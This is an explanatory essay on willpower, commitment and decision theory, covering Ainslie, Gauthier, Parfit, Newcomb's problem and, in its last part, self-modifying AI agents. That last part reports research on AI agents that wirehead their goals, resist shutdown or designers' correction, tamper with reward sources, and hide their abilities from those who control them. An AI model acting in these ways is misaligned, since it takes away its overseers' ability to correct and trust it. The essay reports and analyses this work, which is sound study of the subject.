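In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole formalised the theory for economists. Ainslie notes that they rebuilt much of his bargaining model on quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Their agent does not know how strong her will is. She learns something about it when she feels a craving, but afterwards she cannot reliably recall how strong the craving was or how good her excuse seemed. She remembers her actions more reliably, so she judges her willpower by them, as an outside observer would.

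Before starting something demanding, such as a diet, a person asks whether she is likely to keep it up, and she starts only if she is confident enough. If she gives in today, her later self will have less confidence and may not try again. Today's self cares about those later attempts, so she has a reason to hold out beyond the benefit of one day's dieting.

Lapses can matter more than successes. Suppose a dieter thinks she is equally likely to be strong-willed and never give in, or weak-willed and give in half the time. Holding out once raises the probability that she is strong-willed from 50% to 67%, while giving in once lowers it to zero. Real people are less extreme, since even the strong-willed lapse occasionally, but an observer still learns more from a rare event than from a common one.

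The model also explains strict rules. If the dieter could trust her memory of her excuses, she could eat normally while ill without losing confidence. But people tend to remember their excuses as better than they were, so a dieter who knows this may do best to allow herself none. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that compulsive behaviour such as miserliness and overwork can arise when someone sacrifices too much to protect her good opinion of herself.

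### Whether a choice causes later ones or only indicates them

Bratman objects to the central step in Ainslie's argument. A drinker may prefer a long series of sober evenings to one of drunken evenings, but tonight she can choose only whether to drink tonight. If drinking would only be evidence that she will drink on other evenings, then refusing in order to avoid that evidence looks like taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Under CDT she should take the drink, just as the agent choosing between 50 and 100 should take the 50, because it leaves her 10 better off whatever her later selves do.

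The smoking lesion problem illustrates the objection. Suppose that a drinker's weak will would cause both tonight's drink and all the later ones. Refusing tonight's drink would not strengthen her will, just as refusing a cigarette would not remove a lesion.

Ainslie answers that the drink is more than a symptom, because tonight's choice helps to cause tomorrow's by changing what the drinker expects of herself. She will remember the drink tomorrow and have less faith in her resolution. She will then expect less from another evening's restraint, because she will doubt that it will lead to many more such evenings. Ainslie and colleagues likewise describe a jogger who regards today's run as evidence about later runs and also believes it makes them more likely.

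This reply seems good wherever the later self remembers the choice and learns from it, because a causal reasoner can then count the harm to her later confidence as an effect of drinking. The reply also helps with Bratman's other complaint, that an earlier self will be gone before it can punish a later one for breaking their bargain. In Ainslie's version, the later selves enforce the bargain. They sacrifice nothing by punishing tonight's drinker, because once they have lost their confidence, they will want to drink anyway.

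But suppose the drinker knows that by morning she will have completely forgotten tonight, and that the drink will leave no other trace. Her choice would still be as good a sign of her character, but it could no longer affect her confidence. A causal reasoner would have no reason to refuse for the sake of later evenings, while someone following EDT still might. Monterosso's angel example can't show which kind of reasoning people use, because the angel fixes the smoker's future, so tonight's choice neither influences that future nor provides evidence about it.

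The causal answer also has a problem when a series has a known end. On the last occasion the agent has no later choices to protect, so she takes the 50. On the occasion before, she knows that she will give in next time whatever she does now, so she takes the 50 then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to the first. The bargain over three choices would therefore collapse if each self reasoned causally and knew that the others did. Most resolutions not to smoke avoid this problem because they have no last day. Bénabou and Tirole avoid it even in a short series, because their agent is unsure of her own willpower and her behaviour can still change her beliefs about it.

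An open-ended bargain depends on expectations that sustain themselves. A smoker who expects her later selves to follow her example has a reason to refuse each cigarette. If she thinks instead that one evening's choice won't affect later ones, she has a reason to smoke every time. Either belief is consistent with the behaviour it produces. Ainslie explains how someone who already treats her choices as precedents can keep a resolution, but says less about how she comes to treat them that way. Bénabou and Tirole offer part of an answer, since someone who does not know how strong her will is has good reason to judge it by what she does.

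There is little direct evidence that people expect to learn about themselves in this way. The economists Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Before the first session, they asked participants how much they expected to revise their predictions for the second. Participants showed little awareness that their first performance would help predict their next. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked these people to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their plans as resolutions. He may be right, but the evidence for his central step is then still mainly thought experiments and what people report after a lapse.

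Even if the theory is correct, it does not help the purely selfish traveller in the desert, because she has no later promises that depend on whether she pays. A real traveller might see the payment as a test of whether she keeps her promises in general, and then she would have something to lose by refusing to pay at the cash machine.

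## Whether it is rational to act on a useful disposition

Suppose the traveller in the desert manages to become someone who keeps her promises to drivers. The driver can see this in her face, so he takes her to a cash machine in town. Parfit thought it would be rational for her to make herself trustworthy, but still irrational to pay. Gauthier, who thinks you should drink the toxin after winning the million, would say that paying is rational too.

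### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that people can have reason to limit how far they pursue their own interests, because everyone may end up worse off if each person pursues them directly. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while someone who exploits a cooperative partner gets 4 and leaves the partner with nothing. A straightforward maximizer, who judges each act by its expected payoff, refuses to cooperate because refusing gets her 1 more whatever the other person does.

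A constrained maximizer cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate with her, and with no one else. If everyone can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers get 3 each, while any pair that includes a straightforward maximizer gets only 1 each. A constrained maximizer therefore never does worse than a straightforward one, and does better whenever she meets someone like herself. Gauthier also had a formula for people who can judge each other's dispositions only imperfectly.

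This shows that the disposition is useful, but each constrained maximizer could still get 4 instead of 3 by breaking the agreement once the other can no longer respond. Gauthier then claimed that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. On this view, constrained maximizers act rationally when they cooperate, even in the last round of a series, when a straightforward maximizer has no later cooperation to protect.

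In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) defends this step with a story adapted from David Hume. Two farmers have crops that will ripen a week apart, and both would gain by helping each other harvest. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he doesn't care what happens to his neighbour. Once she has helped him, he will have no reason to help her. She knows this, so they both harvest alone.

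Gauthier rejects the suggestion that the first farmer has done as well as a rational person in his position can. He argues that being rational does not limit what a person can do in the way weak arms would. The farmer can return the help, and would if he thought he had sufficient reason. Gauthier finds it troubling that, if the farmer's reasons all come from the aim of making his life go well, following them should make it go worse.

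### Rational irrationality

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit accepts that such dispositions can be useful but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. In an example he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Threats no longer work on him and he cannot call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. But while the drug lasts, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

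Gauthier answered that these acts were useful, and therefore rational, because they convinced the robber that the man was mad. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows its effects. The beating and burning now achieve nothing, but they still come from a disposition that benefits the man, so Gauthier's view implies that they are rational, which is very hard to believe. The example has less force against *Assure and Threaten*, where Gauthier assesses ways of deliberating, since a man in a drugged frenzy is hardly deliberating.

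Parfit's other example does involve deliberate choices. Two men live on a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats whatever the cost to himself. He has a bomb and plans to enslave the other man by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. The other man can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to a threat. He manages to become one, and the threat-fulfiller sees that threatening him is now pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threat-fulfiller says he will set off the bomb unless the other man gives him a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows the threat is real, but he acts on his disposition and refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

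Becoming a threat-ignorer was a reasonable gamble. In 1986 Gauthier accepted that refusing to hand over the coconut was rational as well. He later held instead that people need not stick to a disposition once they know that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. On this later view, the threat-ignorer could rationally hand over the coconut.

Parfit responded by supposing that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Becoming a threat-ignorer has made his life go better on the whole, even if it kills him today, so Gauthier's revised view still implies that he should refuse. But if he hands over one coconut, he will soon be safe and free.

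Gauthier could retreat further and claim that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still makes one's life go better. That would avoid the problem of the threat-ignorer, but Parfit points out that it would undermine the argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people when they negotiate an agreement, but often doesn't help them when it is time to keep it. The traveller's trustworthiness stopped being useful to her when the car reached town. If she could lose it for the few minutes it takes to walk away from the cash machine, she would be $100 better off.

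### Gauthier's test of 1994

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier offers a more exact test for single commitments. When the time comes to act, the agent compares how well her life will go if she keeps the commitment with how well it would have gone if she had never made any such commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, she should keep it, even though breaking it would be better still. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best for her now.

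Gauthier reaches this test after rejecting two simpler ones. The rule that one should keep every sincere promise is too strict. Someone might promise to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for a very important interview. If missing the meeting would hardly matter to the friend, it seems rational to break the promise.

A rule that requires people to keep only the promises that were rational to make is too lax. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something when he should know that the owner would take $50. It wasn't rational to offer that much, so under this rule he could take the goods and refuse to pay. But nobody would trust a buyer who felt free to do that. Gauthier's test requires him to pay, because getting the goods for $100 is still better for him than no deal.

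Gauthier illustrates threats with two farms that share a lane to the road. The farmer further along the lane plans to stop helping with repairs, because his neighbour nearer the road will need the lane anyway. She threatens to let it fall into ruin if he stops. Suppose a usable lane is worth $500 a year to her and repairing it alone costs her $300. The table applies the test to her threat, assuming it fails to deter him, and to the two familiar cases.

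| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result of never having made it | Result of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the driver | −$100 | −$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Drinking the toxin | $990,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Abandoning the lane | $0 | $200 | $200 |

In each case the agent would do best by breaking the commitment when the time comes. The test compares only the first two results, so the traveller pays and the person with the toxin drinks it, but the farmer repairs the lane.

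The test also helps with some awkward variations on the traveller's bargain. If she learns in town that the driver would have accepted $50, she should still pay him $100, because the deal saved her life. If she misheard him and he would have taken her for nothing, her promise gained her nothing and she can keep the money. She can also keep it if paying would now lead to something worse than dying in the desert.

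Gauthier supports his verdict on the toxin by comparing forming an intention with being physically bound. Suppose you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timed lock that would release the toxin in the morning. If that would satisfy the billionaire, a million dollars would be well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational simply to make up your mind to drink, which would spare you the bad night. But a person tied to the couch has no choice to make in the morning, so someone can agree that the couch would be worth using and still think that a person who is free not to drink should not drink.

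### Why threats fail the test

By the time someone has to keep a promise, it has usually got him what he wanted, as when the farmer has already had help with his harvest. But a person has to carry out a threat only when it has failed, so she then knows that making it did her no good. Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate, but he withdrew that defence in 1994. The farmer with the lane can foresee that she would not carry out her threat, so she cannot sincerely make it, and her neighbour stops helping.

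The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose harvesting alone is worth 5 to you, while exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing. Exchanging help has an expected value of 6.4, so it is the better bet. But if you are unlucky, keeping your promise will leave you with nothing instead of the 5 you would have had without it, and the test then favours breaking it. Your neighbour can foresee this. In Gauthier's example, working alone is worth 9 to her and a promise you will keep only if you are lucky is worth 8, so she will not help you.

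Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies as well as to single commitments. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. By the same reasoning, you could rationally keep a promise that turned out badly because your policy of making such promises has served you well. Carrying out what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, however, would do an agent more harm than the whole policy could ever make up for. A rational agent therefore could not sincerely make such a threat, even if it would almost certainly work.

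Parfit's revised coconut story is again an objection to the test once the test covers policies. The threat-ignorer has gained more from his policy, which once saved his life, than he will lose by dying today. Parfit finished his reply in 1994 without taking *Assure and Threaten* into account, but the objection still applies. Gauthier allows people to change their minds when circumstances differ significantly from what they expected, though he leaves the details for another occasion. The arrival of a rescue party might qualify.

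### Whether the reasons last

In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh accepts Gauthier's standard that people who follow a theory of rationality should do better than they would by following any other. He argues that Gauthier's 1986 and 1994 theories both fail to meet this standard.

MacIntosh's first objection is that a different disposition becomes useful once the traveller has had her ride. In the desert, an intention to pay best serves her desires, but once she is in town, an intention to keep the money best serves those same desires. If she judges her intentions by her desires in both places, she will drop the first intention and adopt the second, and the driver can foresee that. MacIntosh concludes that Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as straightforward maximization.

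Gauthier replied to MacIntosh in correspondence that someone whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the disposition that served her best. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks Gauthier has not described a disposition that would last. Gauthier's 1994 test does not have the traveller ask in town which intention would now be best for her. But she would also do better in town if she stopped using the test, so a defender of Gauthier has to explain why the traveller should keep using it.

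MacIntosh also argues that the later theory gives conflicting advice about threats. He imagines a leader facing a threatened nuclear attack, which she can make less likely only by sincerely intending to retaliate. She wants as little harm as possible, and retaliating would only add to it, so the theory forbids the intention. Following the theory protects her from the unlikely disaster of having to retaliate, but exposes her to the much more likely disaster of being attacked.

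She could also arrange for someone to brainwash her into wanting to retaliate. MacIntosh argues that the theory both requires her to do this, because refusing would make her life go worse, and forbids it, because it would give her a forbidden intention. Parfit would see no contradiction, since he thinks it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The objection is more awkward for Gauthier, who wanted a theory on which rational people would never need to make themselves act irrationally.

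MacIntosh proposes that people should change what they want before they commit themselves. The traveller should come to care more about keeping promises of this kind than about $100. Once in town, she will then want to pay more than she wants to do anything else, so she will have no reason to change back. Likewise, the leader should come to prefer retaliation in the one situation where her threat has failed.

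Under this proposal, nobody has to act against her own desires. But a traveller who cares about her promises for their own sake is no longer purely selfish, so the proposal does not show that a selfish person could rationally pay. It also requires her to change her desires at will, before her water runs out. And if the threat fails, the leader will want to cause the deaths that her threat was meant to prevent.

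### Envying a choice or a disposition

The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, the philosopher Richard Chappell used Parfit's arguments against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written that, if you are rational, "you never end up envying someone else's mere choices." In his example, Rachel takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000, while Irene takes one and leaves with $1 million. He argued that Rachel envies only Irene's choice, which Rachel could have made herself.

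Chappell replies that Rachel envies Irene's disposition, not her choice. Rachel wishes the predictor had seen in her the disposition to take one box, because then the opaque box would have been full. If it had been, she would have liked to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

Chappell also imagines a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons too well. Reasoning badly would then be useful, but it would still be bad reasoning. Some commenters objected that this is not a fair test of a theory of choice, because the demon punishes people for how they think, whatever they do, and no theory can protect people from being punished for using it. The predictor, by contrast, gives the million to anyone who will take one box, whatever their reasons.

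That answers the demon example, but not Chappell's version of the coconut story. In his version, Tom threatens to blow up his neighbour Joe and himself unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore threats, and dies when Tom threatens him again by mistake. Tom, like the predictor, responds only to what Joe would do, so the story is a fair test by the commenters' standard.

One commenter suggested that Joe should have acquired a disposition to ignore every threat except an obvious slip. But this exception might encourage people to fake slips, and Parfit quotes Gauthier as saying that any qualification might make the disposition less valuable in advance. Another commenter argued that the pill was a good bet if mistaken threats are rare enough, and that Joe was unlucky. Chappell can agree, because he is asking whether Joe should refuse to shine the shoes once the bet has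 gone wrong.

Some commenters argued that Rachel's wish makes no sense, because someone who is really disposed to take one box will not take two. If "ought" implies "can", saying that she ought to take both is then pointless. A critic replied that the same reasoning would excuse everyone. People disposed to take both boxes could not be at fault for failing to take one, and people with a fixed fear of losses could not be at fault for giving in to it.

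A better reply is that a perfect predictor forecasts the choice itself, including any last-minute change of mind, so nobody could take both boxes and find the opaque one full. Chappell answered by imagining an imperfect predictor, which can read people's beliefs and desires but not the occasional random noise in their brains. Someone who was disposed to take one box but unexpectedly took both would then end up the richest, and Chappell thinks this would make her choice more rational. Other participants doubted that a random glitch could count as her choice, and if it cannot, Chappell has shown only that she would be lucky.

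Even so, he is right that people who take both boxes already agree that being disposed to take one is more profitable. Someone who thinks it is rational to take one box therefore has to defend the act as well as the disposition.

### Acts or procedures

Gauthier and Parfit can agree that the traveller does best if she is disposed to pay, and that once she is in town, not paying would leave her $100 richer. They disagree about what to assess first. Parfit assesses each act by what it can still achieve, whereas Gauthier assesses the procedure by which an agent makes her choices and counts an act as rational if a rational procedure leads to it.

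Gauthier considers an objection that compares acts to beliefs. A false belief can be useful and still be false, and the objector thinks that a disposition to pay can likewise be useful even though paying is a mistake. Gauthier replies that there is no standard for judging single acts that corresponds to truth for beliefs. The agent ultimately wants her life to go well, and her way of deliberating affects her life through the opportunities it opens as well as the acts it produces. The traveller's willingness to pay costs her $100, but it also gets her a lift.

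He argues that the view he opposes is self-defeating, because people who choose each act for its payoff will sometimes get less of what they want. He does not claim that the view is inconsistent. Parfit replies that the self-interest theory already implies that such people should acquire the useful disposition if they can.

Parfit reports that Shelly Kagan found a further problem in an early version of Gauthier's argument. Gauthier argued from the ordinary self-interest theory that people who accept it would do better to accept his theory instead. But if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two conflict, and if the self-interest theory is false, its implications don't support Gauthier's.

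Gauthier later dropped that starting point, but Parfit thinks he still relied on the benefits of believing his theory. Those benefits are not evidence that the theory is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone named Bertie who wears a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would be useful but false. Gauthier himself accepts that a demon could make it rational to hold false beliefs about rationality.

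Gauthier also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replied that the policy's success depends on the disposition, and that the acts are often just unwelcome side effects. The traveller can be glad she is someone who will pay and still think paying is a mistake.

Parfit's arguments refute the claim that a theory of rationality must be true if believing it is useful. They are less decisive against Gauthier's 1994 account of what makes a way of deliberating rational. Both views have odd implications, since Gauthier has to defend drinking the toxin and Parfit has to allow that a rational person may need to make herself irrational to survive.

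## Agents that can rewrite themselves

Parfit's motorist might need a hypnotist to change his view of rationality, but a program that can edit its own code could make the change directly. It wouldn't need willpower afterwards either, because the edited code makes the later choice. It would still have to work out what to turn itself into, and the change would have to last.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

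Suppose a program that follows CDT gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. At 9 a.m. it will face Newcomb's two boxes, with a predictor that never makes mistakes. If the predictor scans the program's code at 8, it will see any edit made at 7. A version that takes both boxes will find the opaque one empty and get $1,000, while a version that takes only the opaque box will get $1,000,000. Editing the program to take only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it, so CDT recommends the edit, for a gain of $999,000.

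Now suppose the predictor scanned the code at 6. The opaque box is already full or empty, so by CDT's usual reasoning the edit would gain nothing and cost $1,000. The program therefore does not make the edit.

Yudkowsky points out in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* that the predictor is equally well informed in both cases. If it reads the code at 6, it can work out how the program will edit itself at 7 and what the edited version will choose at 9. A program that was going to become a one-boxer would find the opaque box full. But a CDT agent counts only what its edit will cause, and an edit at 7 can't affect what happened at 6. So it still takes both boxes after early scans, and the predictor leaves the opaque one empty.

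Decision theorists call the resulting program Son of CDT. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT* on Arbital, it takes one box if the predictor examined the new program, and both boxes if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and inferred what it would write. Yudkowsky applies the same cut-off to copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the program will cooperate with a copy of itself made after 7 but not with one made at 6. The older copy will have edited itself in the same way, so both refuse and do worse than if they had cooperated.

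*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmailer who exploits the cut-off. A researcher already has a program's original code and can launch an attack that the program can stop only by paying him. He will attack only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program can edit itself before he decides, but it reasons that his forecast comes from the original code, which no edit can change. It concludes that making itself refuse to pay would not prevent an attack and would make one more damaging. So it remains willing to pay, and the researcher, who can predict this, attacks.

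### Imitating a timeless decision-maker

Yudkowsky has argued that many agents would edit themselves to imitate a timeless decision-maker. A timeless decision-maker chooses as if it were determining what its decision procedure outputs everywhere, including in a predictor's model of it. He considered causal and evidential agents that can either stay as they are or become imitators. A causal agent that expects a scan at 8 gains the same $999,000 by becoming an imitator.

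An agent that follows EDT already takes one box in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, but it has other reasons to rewrite itself. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an honest and very accurate predictor writes to the owner of a block of flats and asks for $1,000. The letter says that either the building has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to deal with, or the predictor expects the owner to pay, but not both. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying is good evidence that there are no termites.

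Suppose one building in a hundred has termites. An owner who would pay gets the letter only if her building is sound, so her expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. An owner who would refuse gets it only if her building has termites, and her expected loss is $10,000. EDT therefore favours becoming someone who would refuse before any letter arrives, but favours paying once it has arrived.

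The argument applies to problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's payoff depends only on what it does or would do, not on how it decides. Yudkowsky contrasts Newcomb's predictor with one that fills the box only for agents who choose the first option in alphabetical order. A CDT agent that expected to meet the second predictor would edit itself to choose alphabetically, and would gain nothing by imitating a timeless decision-maker.

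The argument also depends on which edits are available. A CDT agent that can write any program will prefer Son of CDT to a full imitation, because a full imitator would give up $1,000 if the predictor had scanned it before the edit. An EDT agent has a different cut-off. If it was scanned at 6, it would still want to become a one-boxer at 7, because making that edit is good evidence that the predictor filled the box. It stops wanting the edit only once it has seen what is in the box.

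Yudkowsky concludes that causal decision theory (CDT) makes rationality needlessly complicated, because its defenders need one theory of how to choose and another of what a rational agent should turn itself into. An agent who follows timeless decision theory has no wish to become anything else. But Yudkowsky accepts that a bad theory can also imply that agents should follow it. For example, an agent that always chooses the first option in alphabetical order would choose "alphabetical decision theory" over "causal decision theory". Someone who agrees with Parfit can also accept that CDT agents would rewrite themselves, but argue that this shows only that irrationality is sometimes useful.

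### Edits that the edited agent would undo

If an agent can edit itself today, it can probably edit itself again tomorrow, so it could undo the first change. Yudkowsky illustrates this danger with a CDT agent that binds itself by outside means. Before the predictor arrives, the agent would pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. Once the predictor has gone, it would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty.

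An edit can fail in the same way. Suppose the program adds a line that makes it take only the opaque box, but still uses CDT for every other decision, including later edits. After the scan, it calculates that deleting the line would gain it $1,000, so it deletes the line. The predictor foresaw this when it read the code, so the opaque box is empty. Adding a second line that forbids deleting the first does not help, because the program will delete that line too. Liberman made a similar objection to protecting one intention with another, although a smoker may avoid reconsidering, whereas this program recalculates every time.

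The program could make its code impossible to change. Like other forms of binding, this would reduce its flexibility, since it could no longer correct its mistakes. Otherwise, the edit has to change how the program judges later edits. Son of CDT meets this condition. If it considers turning back into a CDT agent after the 8 o'clock scan, it treats the scan as depending on everything it would go on to do, including that edit. It therefore expects the predictor to leave the box empty for a program that would turn back, so it concludes that turning back would cost $999,000.

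Arbital notes that Son of CDT's successors also keep the original cut-off. If Son of CDT wrote a new program at noon with a cut-off at noon, the new program would take both boxes whenever the scan took place between 7 and noon. Son of CDT would count this as a loss, so it gives the new program the 7 o'clock cut-off instead.

Son of CDT therefore has a lasting disposition of the kind that MacIntosh thought Gauthier had failed to describe. It judges its dispositions by all their effects since the cut-off, including their effects on predictions already made, so it would pay a driver who had read its code after that point. This doesn't settle whether paying is rational, and it doesn't help a human traveller much, because she can't rewrite herself so that she won't reconsider in town.

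### Whether an agent would change its goals

Son of CDT wants money as much as the CDT agent did and differs only in how it chooses. An agent that can edit its code could also change what it wants. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will usually try to preserve their goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues modeled this argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way.

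At each step in the model, the agent chooses both an ordinary act and the goals or policy it will have at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing acts. The agent's goals give every step a score between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the score of a step *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is between 0 and 1, and adds the results. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating this total.

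| Agent | Goals it uses to score the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Attitude to editing itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future goals | Present or future policy | Wants to | Comes to care only about surviving |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Indifferent | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Its future policy | Avoids harmful edits | Resists correction |

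Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goals with ones that give every situation the top score of 1. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, while honest play averaging 0.6 a step would add up to only 6.

A hedonistic agent types the command because it scores the future by the goals it will have then. Everitt and colleagues prove that, by the agent's own standard, no policy can do better. Afterwards the agent doesn't care which chess moves it makes. In the worst case, it would care only about continuing to exist so that it keeps getting high scores, and people might find it hard to shut down.

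An ignorant agent expects its present policy to choose all its later moves, whatever command it types now. The edit therefore doesn't change its estimate, and the agent may type the command, or a more damaging one, for no reason. It is like a naive planner. The realistic agent, which is more like a sophisticated planner, foresees that it would stop trying to win after the edit. Because it still wants to win, it leaves its goals alone.

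Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original goals. It can still edit itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that one of the agent's optimal policies involves no self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. The newer guarantee covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, and it does not stop an agent rewarded for winning at chess from tampering with the chess program to get rewards without winning.

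Everitt and colleagues admit that realistic agents perform well by the standard of their original goals almost by definition, since they maximize those goals. The more useful finding is that an agent needs both features, and that even a very capable agent might lack one.

The proof also assumes that an agent's outward acts can affect what it observes next, but its edits to itself cannot. This excludes Newcomb's predictor, which fills the box because of an edit, and the driver in the desert, who responds to what he sees in the traveller's face. If others can read an agent, it may have good reason to change even its goals, as MacIntosh recommended to the traveller. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, note that Omohundro allowed for such exceptions. An agent open to blackmail, for instance, might gain by making itself strongly dislike giving in, provided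 blackmailers could see the change.

An agent that protects its goals is also a problem for its designers if they gave it the wrong ones. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. An agent designed to change its goals gradually as it learns what people want would try to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### Repairing shifting preferences

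The agents in that model discount exponentially, so their earlier and later selves agree about when to take a reward. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (an AI with broad abilities like a human's) that discounts hyperbolically and can edit itself. Its discount factor for a reward *t* days away is 1/(1 + *t*), as in the earlier example of the 50 and the 100. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it can choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it prefers the 30. On Tuesday it will value them at 16 and 15, so it will take the 16 unless it edits itself first.

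It can prevent this on Monday by changing its discount factor to 1/(1 + *t* + *m*), where *m* is the number of days since the edit. On Tuesday *m* is 1, so the 16 is worth 16/2, or 8, and the 30 is worth 30/3, or 10, the same as on Monday. The agent waits without a struggle because it now prefers to. It also doesn't want to undo the edit on Tuesday, because it judges the edit by Monday's weights too.

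The realistic chess player and an agent that always discounts from the current day both judge the future by their present goals. The chess player keeps its goals by leaving its code alone, but the discounting agent's priorities will be different tomorrow unless it changes its code to preserve them.

The self that makes the repair gains a great deal of power, like Strotz's eldest brother tying up the family estate for ever. Strangely, the repair also makes the agent extremely patient, although it never wanted to be patient about rewards close at hand. Before the edit, delaying an immediate reward by a day halved its value. A hundred days after the edit, the same delay reduces its value by only about 1%, because the agent still weighs dates as it did on the day of the edit.

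Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why such an agent might not repair itself. Its designers may have made the repair impossible, or the repair may conflict with another of its goals. If it is racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, it might lose too much by taking even a few nanoseconds for the repair. It might also delay the repair to hide its abilities from the people who control it.

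The agent might instead bind its later self. One method they suggest is to make the later self less intelligent or restrict its information. The later self, knowing that its predecessor was the better judge, might then decide to follow the old plan. This could easily go wrong, since a weakened agent is more likely to make mistakes and the earlier self cannot foresee every situation. The repaired discount factor also has a weakness, because it depends on a clock. Under relativity, less time passes for an agent that travels near the speed of light or close to a black hole than for one that stays behind, so a later self might choose its route to change its own preferences.

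Miller and Yampolskiy describe these possibilities informally, without modelling when an agent would choose each one. They also claim that if an AI's goals emerged unpredictably, its preferences would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting produce inconsistency. But this does not follow, since the process that produces the goals might strongly favour some ways of discounting over others.

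### Trusting a successor

An agent that leaves its later self alone must in some sense trust it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define this kind of trust as not preferring to modify the other agent when given the opportunity. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with them is not motivated to change them over time, so they repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. Causal decision theory (CDT) does not tile in an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem. The same definitions apply when a person decides whether to rely on an AI system, or when an AI system has the chance to interfere with people who want to correct it.

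An agent usually cannot work out everything its successor will do, because the successor has to think about situations the agent has not thought through, and it may be more intelligent. Demski and colleagues therefore require a good account of tiling to allow for an agent that cannot predict its successor's choices, a requirement known as the Vingean principle. Such an agent has to base its trust on general facts about how the successor chooses.

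Early work on tiling studied agents that perform an act only if they can prove from certain axioms that it is safe. Suppose such an agent wants to build a successor that uses the same rule and the same axioms. It cannot check every one of the successor's acts in advance, so it needs to prove that any act the successor proves safe really is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits how far an agent can trust the proofs of a successor that uses the same axioms. The theorem applies to any system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any statement, if the system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The statement could be that some disastrous act is safe. If the agent could prove that a proof of this statement would be reliable, it could prove that the act is safe. An agent that could prove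 all its successor's proofs reliable could therefore prove that any act is safe, and its own proofs would be worthless.

The agent can avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove to be reliable. But the successor would have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof, so it does not mean that self-trust is always irrational. In the same year, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent only has to expect its successor to choose well. But Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not show that any agent of this kind would leave its successors alone.

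### Tiling results for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues offer such results for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. Under UDT, an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to before making its present observations. In a version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, covering every situation it might meet.

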